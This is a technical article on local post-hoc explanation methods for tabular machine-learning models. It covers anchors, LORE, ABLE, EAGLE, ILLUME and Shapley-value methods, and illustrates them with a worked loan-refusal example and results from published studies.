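Here z is a row drawn at random from a chosen distribution. The aim is to find the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ, which is often set to 0.95.

A table with many columns has too many possible rules to test them all, so the search builds rules one condition at a time. It starts with the empty rule, adds each possible condition separately to form candidates, and estimates each candidate's precision from a sample of queries. It runs further queries mainly on candidates whose estimates are too close to rank, then keeps the best few and extends each by another condition. A candidate qualifies once the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds τ, which gives a known level of confidence that the rule is precise enough.

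In the loan example, suppose z is equally likely to be any of the eight rows. Half of them lead to a refusal, so the empty rule has a precision of 0.50. A rule with one condition, such as "has late payments", has a precision of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.50. A rule with any two of the applicant's three values has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. Adding the third condition lowers coverage to 0.125 without improving precision. The search therefore finds three equally good anchors, one for each pair.

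Precision depends on the chosen distribution as well as on the model. The rule "has late payments" correctly predicts a refusal whenever at least one of the other two problems is also present. If those two problems occur independently, each in 10% of rows, the rule's precision is 19%. If each occurs in 80% of rows, precision rises to 96% and the rule qualifies as an anchor. Two lenders using the same model could therefore give the same applicant different anchors because their customers differ.

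Coverage similarly affects which of the three pairs the search reports. If a high debt ratio and late payments are the most common pair among the sampled rows, the search will report that pair. The applicant does not learn that low income together with either of these would also have been enough for a refusal. Someone given this anchor might expect to get the loan after clearing the late payments, but the lender would still refuse. An anchor identifies values that are enough to keep the decision the same, but changing one of them may not change the decision.

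Still, an anchor is a definite claim that anyone with access to the model can test by sampling more rows. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort than people given linear explanations. The Alan Turing Institute warns that anchors require numerical columns to be split into bins, that the search may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high, and that checking precision takes many queries when there are many columns.

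### LORE's local decision trees

LORE also produces rules, but it gets them from a small decision tree. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) date LORE to 2018 and classify it, like LIME and anchors, as a local, post-hoc and model-agnostic method.

LORE generates artificial rows with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines rows and keeps the most suitable ones. It produces two groups of rows similar to the applicant's, one that receives the same decision from the model and one that receives the opposite decision. LORE then trains a decision tree on these rows and the model's decisions. The training data therefore includes examples from both sides of the model's decision boundary, which random sampling near the applicant may not provide.

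The path from the top of the tree to the applicant's leaf gives the rule behind the decision. Paths to leaves with the opposite decision show which conditions would have to change. In the loan example, a tree that splits first on late payments and then on debt ratio puts the applicant in the leaf "late payments and a high debt ratio, so refuse". Every path to an approval requires changes to at least two of the applicant's features, so the tree correctly shows that no single change would lead to approval.

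A tree can represent the interaction that LIME's linear surrogate averages away. A tree with six leaves reproduces all eight decisions. But the three features are equally useful for the first split, and starting with a different one could produce a different rule for the same applicant. The rule describes the tree, so it may be wrong about the model where the two disagree. Unlike the anchor search, LORE does not test the rule's precision on the model before reporting it.

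### Sampling at the decision boundary

A newer method, *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025), addresses the problem LIME had with the loan decision, where all the nearby rows were refusals. It generates up to 150 rows very close to the applicant's. For each one, it searches for a small change that flips the model's decision, then for a small change to the changed row that flips it back. The two resulting rows lie just on either side of the decision boundary. A logistic regression trained on all these pairs approximates the boundary near the applicant, and its weights are the explanation.

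The team tested ABLE on deep networks, which is unusual for this kind of method. They trained an MLP, a TabNet and a TabTransformer on each of six datasets. Three of ABLE's four variants need the network's gradients, so they are not model-agnostic. The fourth, ABLE_HSJ, only needs to query the network. Its surrogates had an average R² of 0.831, compared with 0.502 for LIME. For an MLP trained on a forest-cover dataset, R² was 0.863 with ABLE_HSJ and 0.026 with LIME.

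This comparison favours ABLE, because the team scored each method on rows from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood is very small, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough area. The results also varied, and LIME scored higher than ABLE_HSJ for TabNet on census income data (0.946 against 0.744).

Stability improved much less than fit. Khadka and colleagues added a little noise to each case and measured the overlap between the top five features before and after, where 1 means the same five. ABLE_HSJ averaged 0.901, LIME 0.878, and GLIME, a LIME variant that draws more of its rows near the case, 0.903. ABLE_HSJ was also slower, taking 2 to 4 seconds per explanation compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME.

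Categorical features cause the same trouble here as they do for gradients, because the ABLE team converted each category into a number and added a little noise. They list all 23 features of their credit dataset as categorical, so ABLE's strong results there (0.948 with an MLP) may apply to a boundary among rows of values that no applicant could have.

### Choosing queries by what they add

LIME draws its rows without regard to how useful each one is. With a slow model, such as a large foundation model, this wastes time. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) proposes EAGLE, a method that chooses which rows to query and reports how uncertain each weight is.

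EAGLE treats the surrogate's weights as unknown quantities with a probability distribution, which narrows as answers come in. It begins with 10 random rows. It then repeatedly generates 1,000 candidates and queries the 10 with the highest values of

π(z) zᵀVz,

where π(z) is the closeness of row z to the case and V describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The best candidates are close to the case and differ from it in ways that earlier queries have not yet covered.

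With 500 queries per explanation, Chugh and colleagues measured how far the top five features overlapped between repeated runs on the same case.

| Dataset | EAGLE | LIME | Tilia (a local decision tree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.802 | 0.772 | 0.834 |
| German credit | 0.775 | 0.645 | 0.721 |
| Adult income | 0.822 | 0.669 | 0.783 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 0.785 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

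EAGLE improves substantially on LIME on three of the four datasets. But the models were random forests, which return predictions quickly, and choosing the rows took much longer than running the model on them. On COMPAS, an explanation took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE and 0.11 seconds with LIME, so LIME could have used tens of thousands of queries in the same time. EAGLE makes more sense for a model whose queries are slow or expensive, and the team did not test it on a deep tabular model.

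V depends on which rows EAGLE has queried, not on the model's outputs, so the method cannot detect an interaction and direct more queries to it. The theory behind EAGLE assumes that the model is linear near the case, apart from random noise. In the loan example, enough queries would give a very narrow interval around a single weight for low income, even though the true effect is 0.10 in some rows and 0.20 in another. A narrow interval shows that more queries would hardly change the weight, not that one weight describes the effect adequately.

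### Training one explainer for every case

LIME, LORE, ABLE and EAGLE all fit a new surrogate for each case. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) presents ILLUME, which instead trains a neural network once on a table of cases and the original model's predictions for them. For any row x, the network outputs a matrix W(x) that turns the original features into a new set, z = W(x)x. A single logistic regression or decision tree then predicts the original model's decisions from z for all cases.

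Each new feature is a weighted sum of the original ones, so ILLUME can translate the simple model back. With logistic regression, the weight of original feature j is

ψⱼ(x) = Σ βᵣ Wⱼᵣ(x),

where βᵣ is the weight of new feature r. The βs are the same for everyone, while W(x) differs from case to case. A penalty during training discourages W(x) from changing abruptly between similar rows.

Piaggesi and colleagues first tested ILLUME on synthetic classifiers for which they knew the correct explanations. They scored each method by the cosine similarity between its explanations and the correct ones, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional. With four features, ILLUME scored 0.588, LIME 0.420 and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, 0.303. With 64 features, 48 of them irrelevant, all three methods' explanations bore little resemblance to the correct ones, with scores of 0.077, 0.054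 and 0.030 in the same order.

On 18 real datasets, where the true reasons are unknown, the team measured whether similar cases got similar explanations. LIME (0.978) scored slightly higher than ILLUME (0.959). The team also measured whether cases with similar predictions got similar explanations. On this measure, ILLUME (0.656) scored far higher than LIME (0.230), although SHAP scored highest. ILLUME's rules also scored higher than those of LORE and anchors on both measures. The models were all boosted trees, so it is unclear how well these results carry over to deep networks.

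ILLUME's clearest advantage is speed. On a synthetic table with 16 features, it trained in under ten seconds and then explained each case in a few milliseconds. LIME took 3 seconds per case with 4 features and 27 seconds with 32. A bank that explains thousands of refusals a day would save a lot of computing time.

But sometimes ILLUME's simple model predicts a different decision from the one it is supposed to explain. ILLUME then uses the explanation for the most similar case that received the same decision and whose decision the simple model predicts correctly. On the synthetic tables, the logistic version predicted 88% of decisions correctly with four features and 73% with 64. At those rates, 12% to 27% of people would receive an explanation computed for someone else.

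## Shapley values: dividing one prediction among its features

LIME's weights for the refused loan depend on a kernel width that someone has to choose, and they need not add up to the model's score. With all rows weighted equally, they imply a score of 0.275 for an applicant the model scored at 0.30. Shapley values avoid both problems. They divide the whole gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the features, and a few conditions determine each feature's share.

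Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how partners could divide a joint profit when each one's contribution depends on who else takes part. In the loan example, the features are the partners, and they share a loss of 0.50.

### Averaging over every order

Start with the reference applicant's row and replace its values with the refused applicant's, one at a time. Each replacement changes the score, and the size of the change depends on which replacements came before it. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Low income (I), a high debt ratio (D) and late payments (L) can come in six orders:

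| Order | Change from I | Change from D | Change from L |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, L | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| I, L, D | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| D, I, L | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| D, L, I | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| L, I, D | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| L, D, I | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.117 | −0.167 | −0.217 |

Every row of the table adds up to −0.50, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

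In general, let F be the set of all d features, and let v(S) be the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S of F that leave out j. The first bracket is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before j. The second is the change that j then makes. The rule v is called the value function. Analysts define it in several ways, and a different definition or a different reference applicant can change every attribution.

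### Why the axioms leave only one answer

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list the four conditions, or axioms, behind the formula:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference in every combination get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
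- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of other scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Shapley proved that only one formula satisfies all four. The loan example shows why. Its gap breaks into five pieces. On their own, low income lowers the prediction by 0.10, a high debt ratio by 0.15 and late payments by 0.25. Low income and a high debt ratio together lower it by a further 0.10. These four pieces add up to 0.60, but the prediction for the applicant with all three problems is only 0.50 lower, so the fifth piece raises the prediction by 0.10 when all three are present.

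By linearity, we can divide each piece separately and add up the results. Late payments play no part in the extra loss from income and debt together, so by the dummy axiom they get none of it. By symmetry, income and debt take equal shares, and by efficiency those shares are 0.05 each. By the same reasoning, each of the three features gets a third of the last piece. The axioms therefore allow only one value for late payments, −0.25 + 0.10/3 = −0.217.

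Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same formula from different conditions. The main one is consistency, which means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other features. Consistency is perhaps easier to accept than linearity, since it would be hard to defend an attribution that fell as the feature's effect grew.

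Efficiency rules out some reasonable alternatives. One is an equally weighted average of a feature's effect over the four combinations of the other two features, which gives −0.125, −0.175 and −0.225. These are the Banzhaf values, which are also LIME's weights when all rows count equally. They add up to −0.525, which is larger in magnitude than the total to be divided.

Still, the axioms are rules for dividing a number. Splitting the extra effect that income and debt have together equally between them is a convention, and nothing in the model requires it. Someone who attributed all of that effect to the debt ratio would not be wrong about the model.

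### Why a large attribution is not advice

Late payments have the largest attribution, so an applicant might reasonably try to address those first. Without them, the model gives this applicant 0.45 instead of 0.30, and the lender still refuses. Adding the attribution of 0.217 back to 0.30 overestimates the new score as 0.517, which would be enough for an approval.

The attribution is an average over the orders in which features can be added. In most of these orders, late payments are added before at least one of the other two problems and lower the score by 0.25. This applicant already has both other problems, so removing the late payments would raise the score by only 0.15. Lowering the debt ratio instead would also raise it by 0.15, so the applicant would gain as much from changing the second-ranked feature as from changing the top-ranked one.

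Explaining the decision instead of the score doesn't help. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the second problem added always changes the decision to a refusal, whichever problem it is. Each feature is second in a third of the orders, so each gets an attribution of one third. This divides responsibility fairly, but the applicant can't learn from it that two of the three problems must be removed to get an approval.

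### Interactions between features

Part of the trouble is that one number per feature has no room for effects that features have only in combination. Shapley interactions add numbers for groups of features. For income and debt, the interaction when the features in S already have the applicant's values is

v(S ∪ {I, D}) − v(S ∪ {I}) − v(S ∪ {D}) + v(S).

Without late payments this is 0.45 − 0.70 − 0.65 + 0.80 = −0.10. With late payments it is 0.30 − 0.45 − 0.40 + 0.55 = 0. The Shapley interaction for the pair is the average of the two, −0.05. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024), which presents an open-source library for computing these values, calls a positive result synergy and a negative one redundancy. Those labels can confuse here, because both features lower the score. The negative sign means that together they lower it more than their separate effects would suggest.

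The other two pairs each have an interaction of +0.05. One standard version then adjusts the single-feature numbers so that everything still adds up to −0.50. Income stays at −0.117 and debt at −0.167, but late payments move to −0.267. With these six numbers, the predicted score without late payments is 0.80 − 0.117 − 0.167 − 0.05 = 0.467, so the explanation now correctly implies a refusal. The numbers also give the correct decision in the other seven cases in the example. The drawback is length, because a table with 20 features has 190 pairs and few applicants would read them.

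### KernelSHAP

Averaging over orders is simple with three features but slow with many. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same numbers come out of a regression, much like LIME's. Their method, KernelSHAP, looks for the φ's that minimise

Σ π(S) [ v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φⱼ ]²,

where the outer sum runs over subsets S and the inner one over the features in S. The weight is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ],

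where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the software treats these two as fixed requirements: φ₀ must equal the reference score, and φ₀ plus all the attributions must equal the applicant's score.

LIME gives the most weight to rows that resemble the applicant, whereas KernelSHAP gives the most weight to rows that either differ from the applicant in one feature or share only one. With 20 features, a row that shares 1 or 19 of the applicant's values gets nearly 50,000 times the weight of a row that shares 10. The heavily weighted rows show most directly what a feature contributes when it is added first or last. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's kernel as a heuristic choice because, for most settings, its weights violate either consistency or the requirement that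 the attributions add up.

In the loan example, the six mixed rows all get a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns −0.117, −0.167 and −0.217 exactly. The regression is still a linear summary of a nonlinear model, so it again predicts 0.517 instead of 0.45 for the applicant without the late payments.

### The number of subsets and the error from sampling

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ᵈ subsets, since each feature is either in or out. That is 8 subsets with three features, about a million with 20, and about a billion with 30. Many analysts also average v(S) over a set of reference cases instead of using a single one. With 100 reference cases, each subset takes 100 queries.

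KernelSHAP therefore samples subsets with probability proportional to the kernel and fits the regression to that sample. Different samples give different attributions. In the loan example, a run that drew only the three rows with a single problem would return −0.10, −0.15 and −0.25, with late payments clearly first. A run that drew only the three rows with two problems would return −0.133, −0.183 and −0.183, with debt and late payments tied. Both sets add up to −0.50 because the regression forces them to, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual attributions are right.

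Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied this error by explaining one prediction from census income data 250 times. Nearly all of the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. They also built a version that provably has no bias, but its results varied more, so they recommend the original. The unbiased version's variance is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled subsets, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many queries. The original appears to behave similarly.

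Two of their improvements add little computation. Paired sampling adds the complement of every subset it draws. In the loan example, it would always include the row with the other two problems alongside the row with low income alone, so neither of the lopsided runs above could happen. The second improvement estimates the uncertainty in each attribution, which lets the software stop once the errors are small enough. A lender that reports the top two or three reasons would at least want to know whether the third and fourth are distinguishable.

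### Tabular foundation models and caching

A thousand queries to a small MLP take almost no time. A tabular foundation model also has to process the labelled table D again for each query, unless the software stores the result.

Calculating Shapley values can reuse stored results, because D stays fixed and only the artificial rows change. *TabPFN-3* stores the labelled rows' keys and values, the intermediate results that a new row's attention draws on. The network still has to compare each artificial row with the stored rows, but it doesn't have to recompute their keys and values. Prior Labs timed this with the shapiq library on a single GPU, using 1,024 subsets per explanation and averaging over 10 repetitions. Caching made the calculation up to 120 times faster. With 200,000 labelled rows and 500 features, explaining one case took 1.08 seconds.

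That is fast enough for a lender to explain every refusal, although the test measured only speed. With 500 features, 1,024 subsets amount to only about two per attribution, so the results could vary a lot from run to run. More subsets would reduce the variation but take proportionally longer.

Whether caching works also depends on how the analyst leaves features out. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) use the fact that TabPFN, a foundation model, needs no training on the lender's table. To find the prediction without income, the analyst can delete the income column and run TabPFN on the shorter table, whereas an ordinary network would need retraining for every subset of features. But each subset now has its own table, so a stored version of the full table can't be reused.

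### Learning to produce attributions

If a lender has to explain thousands of cases, it can train a network to go straight from a row to its attributions. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to do this without first computing any Shapley values to learn from. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a row x and draw a subset S with the Shapley kernel's probabilities.
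2. Obtain v(S) and the reference score v(∅).
3. Have the explainer network output an attribution φⱼ(x) for every feature.
4. Adjust the network to reduce [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φⱼ(x) ]², where the sum covers the features in S.

FastSHAP trains a single network, the explainer, to fit KernelSHAP's regression for all rows at once. The explainer's outputs may not add up to the exact total, so FastSHAP spreads any difference equally over the features. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible explainer gives exact Shapley values.

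Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on tables of census, bankruptcy and news data with 12 to 96 features. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per case to match FastSHAP's accuracy, or 250 to 1,000 with paired sampling. FastSHAP shifts the computation to training its explainer. They report training times only for images, where one explainer took more than 11 hours to train and then explained 1,000 images in about two seconds. KernelSHAP took seven and a half hours to explain the same images. A lender that adds new loans to a foundation model's table every month would probably have to keep retraining the explainer.

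ViaSHAP makes the attributions part of the prediction. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, train a network to output one number per feature and add these up to get the score. The training loss penalizes both wrong predictions and numbers that differ from the network's own Shapley values. The second penalty is the FastSHAP loss, with the network's own predictions on partly masked rows serving as v(S).

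On 25 datasets, with all models at default settings, the version of ViaSHAP built on a Kolmogorov–Arnold network had the best average rank by AUC, though its lead over XGBoost and random forests was not statistically significant. This kind of network learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Versions built on ordinary MLPs predicted significantly worse. When Alkhatib and colleagues trained FastSHAP to explain the same Kolmogorov–Arnold network, its attributions were less accurate than ViaSHAP's own. However, a lender can use FastSHAP to explain a model it already has, whereas using ViaSHAP means replacing that model.

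ShapPFN, introduced in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026), applies the same approach to a foundation model. Sena and Azevedo gave nanoTabPFN, a small teaching version of TabPFN, one output for a baseline and another for each feature's contribution, then trained it on 256,000 synthetic tables with both losses. Given a new table, the trained model returns predictions and attributions together.

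ShapPFN's attributions were compared with KernelSHAP's on 14 datasets with few features, using 150 reference rows and explaining 50 cases from each. The average time per dataset was 0.06 seconds for ShapPFN and 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Two datasets account for three quarters of KernelSHAP's total time, but its median of about two minutes was still far longer than ShapPFN's average. The two sets of attributions agreed closely, with an average R² of 0.963.

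The second loss is essential. Without it, the same architecture still produced contributions that added up to its prediction, but R² fell to 0.179. Mesomorphic networks had the same weakness, in that their individual contributions could be wrong even when they added up to the prediction.

ShapPFN gives up some accuracy. Its AUC averaged 0.848 over 45 datasets, the same as nanoTabPFN's and slightly below a random forest's 0.851. TabPFN v2 reached 0.872, and newer foundation models have since overtaken it by a wide margin. A lender would currently get better predictions from TabPFN-3 with caching, but would wait about a second for each explanation.

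### What agreement with KernelSHAP establishes

Researchers compare faster methods against KernelSHAP because its estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the number of subsets grows. Jethani et al. and Alkhatib et al. both ran it until it converged. A high R² against these converged values is good evidence that the faster method computes the same quantity for the same model.

Sena and Azevedo ran KernelSHAP on ShapPFN itself, so the 0.963 shows that ShapPFN reports its own Shapley values well. It isn't evidence about the attributions of TabPFN-3 or any other model a lender might use. The comparison also can't test the value function, because both methods fill in missing features from other rows of the table. If the resulting artificial rows are unrealistic, both methods will be wrong in the same way. Alkhatib and colleagues add that even accurate Shapley values may not reflect causes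 and can mislead people who read them as causal.

Two methods can also match closely on average but rank the features differently. On a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, ShapPFN's R² was 0.958, but its rank correlation with KernelSHAP was only 0.848. If the same happened with loan data, an applicant who received only the top few reasons could get different ones depending on which method the lender used.

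## What it means to leave a feature out of a table row

Shapley values depend on v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. A trained network cannot produce this output because it needs a value for every feature. The analyst has to choose values for the omitted features, and that choice can change which feature ranks first in the explanation. LIME and anchors raise the same problem because they also replace some of the applicant's values.

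### Four definitions of "unknown"

Write x_S for the applicant's values on the known features and S̄ for the features left out. The simplest choice is to take the missing values from one fixed reference row r:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄).

This definition, which the loan example has used so far, needs only one query per subset. But Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* and warn that the results are highly sensitive to the choice of reference.

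Marginal averaging uses many reference rows:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)].

In practice, the analyst takes perhaps 100 past applicants, copies each one's values into the left-out cells, and averages the model's 100 outputs. Each set of copied values fits together because it comes from one person, but it may not fit the applicant's own values. LIME's default sampling draws every column separately, so it breaks the relationships among the left-out features as well as their relationships with the rest of the row.

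Conditional averaging covers only people who share the applicant's known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If the only known feature is an age of 22, leaving out the other features means using the model's average output for 22-year-olds. This average is hard to calculate when several features are known, because few or no past applicants will match on all of them.

The last option is to build a new model without the missing columns:

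v(S) = f_S(x_S).

This is practical mainly for foundation models, which need no retraining when columns are deleted.

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the conditional average, but KernelSHAP approximates it with the marginal average. The two are equal if the left-out features are independent of the known ones, which is rare in real tables. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether this approximation is a flaw or an accidental improvement.

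### Changing the reference applicant

The reference applicant in the loan example has no problems. Suppose the lender instead uses a reference applicant who has the same low income as the applicant being explained but no other problems. This reference scores 0.70, which leaves a gap of 0.40 to explain. Income is the same in both rows, so its attribution is 0. A high debt ratio lowers the score by 0.25 if it comes first and by 0.15 if it comes second. The same is true of late payments, so each feature gets the average, −0.20.

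| Reference applicant's problems | Reference score | Low income | High debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | −0.117 | −0.167 | −0.217 |
| Low income | 0.70 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| High debt ratio | 0.65 | −0.150 | 0 | −0.200 |
| Late payments | 0.55 | −0.100 | −0.150 | 0 |

All four rows are correct for the same model and applicant. The first explains why the applicant scored lower than someone with no problems, and the second explains why the applicant scored lower than someone equally poor. An explanation is therefore incomplete unless it states the comparison. US credit rules accept more than one comparison group.

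With marginal averaging, a feature's attribution is the average of the attributions it gets from each reference row. If half the reference rows match the first line of the table and half match the second, income gets −0.058. Adding more low-income people to the reference data would shrink that attribution further. Software often draws the reference rows at random, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs can then give different explanations for the same case and model. A lender can avoid this source of variation by keeping its reference data fixed and recording the data with each explanation.

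### Two models that agree on every real applicant

A small example shows why the choice between marginal and conditional averaging matters. Half of a lender's past applicants are 22 years old with 2 years of credit history, and the other half are 50 with 20 years. Model A uses only credit history and model B uses only age, but both score the younger group 0.40 and the older group 0.80. The models differ only on rows that mix the two groups, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of credit history.

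A 22-year-old applicant scores 0.20 below the average of 0.60. The Shapley values divide that gap as follows:

| Method | Age | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, model A | 0 | −0.20 |
| Marginal, model B | −0.20 | 0 |
| Conditional, either model | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Marginal averaging correctly assigns zero to the feature that each model ignores, but it requires scoring unrealistic rows, such as one for a person who started borrowing at the age of two.

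Conditional averaging never includes such a person. If we first learn that the applicant is 22, we also know that the credit history is 2 years long, so the expected score falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and learning the history changes nothing further. If we learn the history first, it accounts for the whole fall. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of the fall, even though model A never uses age.

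A deep network may behave like neither model, because training on real applicants does little to determine its output for the impossible row. Suppose a network agrees with model A everywhere else but gives the 22-year-old with 20 years of credit history a score of 1.00. The marginal attributions become +0.05 for age and −0.25 for credit history, so being young now appears to have helped the applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes outputs on such off-distribution inputs as extrapolation. A proof in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) implies that a dishonest provider can also choose these outputs to make explanations look harmless, without changing any real applicant's score.

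### The case for marginal averaging

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that marginal averaging is the right definition rather than an approximation. They distinguished a person's real age from the number in the model's age field. An analyst can change that number without changing the other fields, even though nobody's real age could change in isolation.

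In causal terms, typing a number into a field is an intervention on the model's input. Because this does not change the other fields, the expected output is the marginal average. Calculating it requires no theory of how age and credit history affect each other in the world. Conditional averaging uses the statistical relationship between age and credit history, so the attribution for age includes some of the effect of credit history. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024), a paper from the bank Capital One, also concludes on causal grounds that marginal averaging is preferable.

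The argument is persuasive when someone wants to know which features the model uses. If a refused applicant saw that age accounted for half the gap, they might reasonably, but wrongly, suspect that model A discriminates by age.

The experiments by Janzing and colleagues add less than their argument. They used linear models and defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this on both simulated and real data. However, for a linear model that product is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison favored marginal Shapley values by definition.

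### The case for conditional averaging

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, hold that v(S) should instead be the best estimate of the model's output given only the features in S. The conditional average is the best estimate in the sense that it has the smallest expected squared error. Marginal averaging ignores what the known features reveal about the others. The software paper *shapr* (2025) adds that a model's output on implausible combinations has little practical relevance.

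To estimate the conditional average, Aas and colleagues give each past applicant k a weight of exp(−D_S² / 2σ²), where D_S measures how far that person is from the applicant on the known features. They copy each past applicant's remaining values into the row, as in marginal averaging, and take the weighted average of the model's outputs. A small σ keeps the rows realistic but bases the average on few people, while a very large σ makes all the weights equal and gives the marginal average.

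This works well when up to about three features are known. With more known features, too few people are similar, so the team instead assumed that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. In a simulation with ten skewed features, the combined method had an average error of 0.199, compared with 1.182 for KernelSHAP. The simulation measured error against the true conditional Shapley value, so this test also assumed that the conditional definition was the right one. It does show that the two definitions can give very different values.

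The conditional method and KernelSHAP can even disagree about whether features raise or lower a prediction. One study used both to explain a boosted-tree model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the same group of related features raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to the conditional method, but lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP.

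### What the explanation is for

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither the marginal nor the conditional definition is right in general. Marginal values describe the model, while conditional values also describe the correlations in the data.

In one study, researchers trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from health-survey data on 25,535 people, without using body mass index as an input. Conditional averaging still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. This would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses, but it could help an auditor. If a lender has removed age from its table, conditional values can reveal that the scores still correlate with age through other columns.

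To test whether marginal or conditional averaging is more helpful to loan applicants, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In a second experiment, the team simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and conditional values recovered more of the 40. The model had used single genes from correlated groups, and conditional averaging spread the credit back over each group.

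A refused applicant is asking about the lender's model, so marginal values seem the better fit. But the evidence for this comes from linear models, which behave predictably on rows unlike any in the data. Deep networks may not, so a lender using marginal values to explain a deep network should at least check how many of the artificial rows are unrealistic.

The choice may matter less to some readers than this dispute suggests. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions in 3,735 case reviews, and none reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate.

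### Columns calculated from other columns

Some unrealistic rows are merely rare, while others break a rule that holds for every real row in the table. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example in which a table of loan applicants includes both age and life stage, and age determines life stage. KernelSHAP evaluates rows such as a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". It ranks life stage as the main reason for one applicant's prediction, with an attribution of 0.23.

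RelShap finds such rules in the database or the data and applies them to every artificial row. If age is known to be 35, life stage has to be "middle". In the example, this lowers the attribution of life stage to exactly zero, and age becomes the main reason.

Lee and colleagues also built a predictor that depends only on age for valid rows but adds an amount based on life stage for invalid ones. KernelSHAP broke the rule in 31.8% of the feature subsets, a conditional method in 4.8%, and RelShap in none. KernelSHAP ranked life stage first more often as the added amount grew, while RelShap always ranked age first. Someone who agrees with Janzing could reply that this predictor does use life stage and that KernelSHAP reports it correctly.

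On nine datasets, an average of 64% to 74% of the subsets that standard methods evaluated broke at least one rule of this kind. RelShap treats the rules as correct, but a small table may suggest a rule that holds only by coincidence.

The debt-to-income ratio in the loan example raises a similar problem. Suppose the applicant earns €2,000 a month and pays €900 towards debts, a ratio of 45%, while the reference applicant earns €4,000 and pays €800, a ratio of 20%. A row that combines the reference applicant's income with the applicant's ratio implies debt payments of €1,800, about twice what either person pays. The analyst can instead treat income and debt payments as the features and recalculate the ratio for each artificial row. This keeps every row consistent and divides the ratio's effect between income and debt payments.

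*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) lets a change in one feature carry over to the features it causes. It separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. The method requires someone to specify which features cause which, and a lender may not know.

### Categories and empty cells

Many models represent a categorical feature as several columns of ones and zeros, which is called one-hot encoding. A self-employed applicant has a one under "self-employed" and a zero under "retired", and a retired reference applicant has the reverse. If the explanation method replaces these columns separately, it creates applicants who are both self-employed and retired, and others who are neither. The simple remedy is to replace all of the feature's columns together and give them one attribution.

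Some reference values also make no sense for categories. The average of a "retired" column might be 0.3, a value no person can have. Conditional methods have trouble with categories too, because a normal distribution describes them poorly. Aas and colleagues note that a feature with hundreds of categories produces hundreds of columns.

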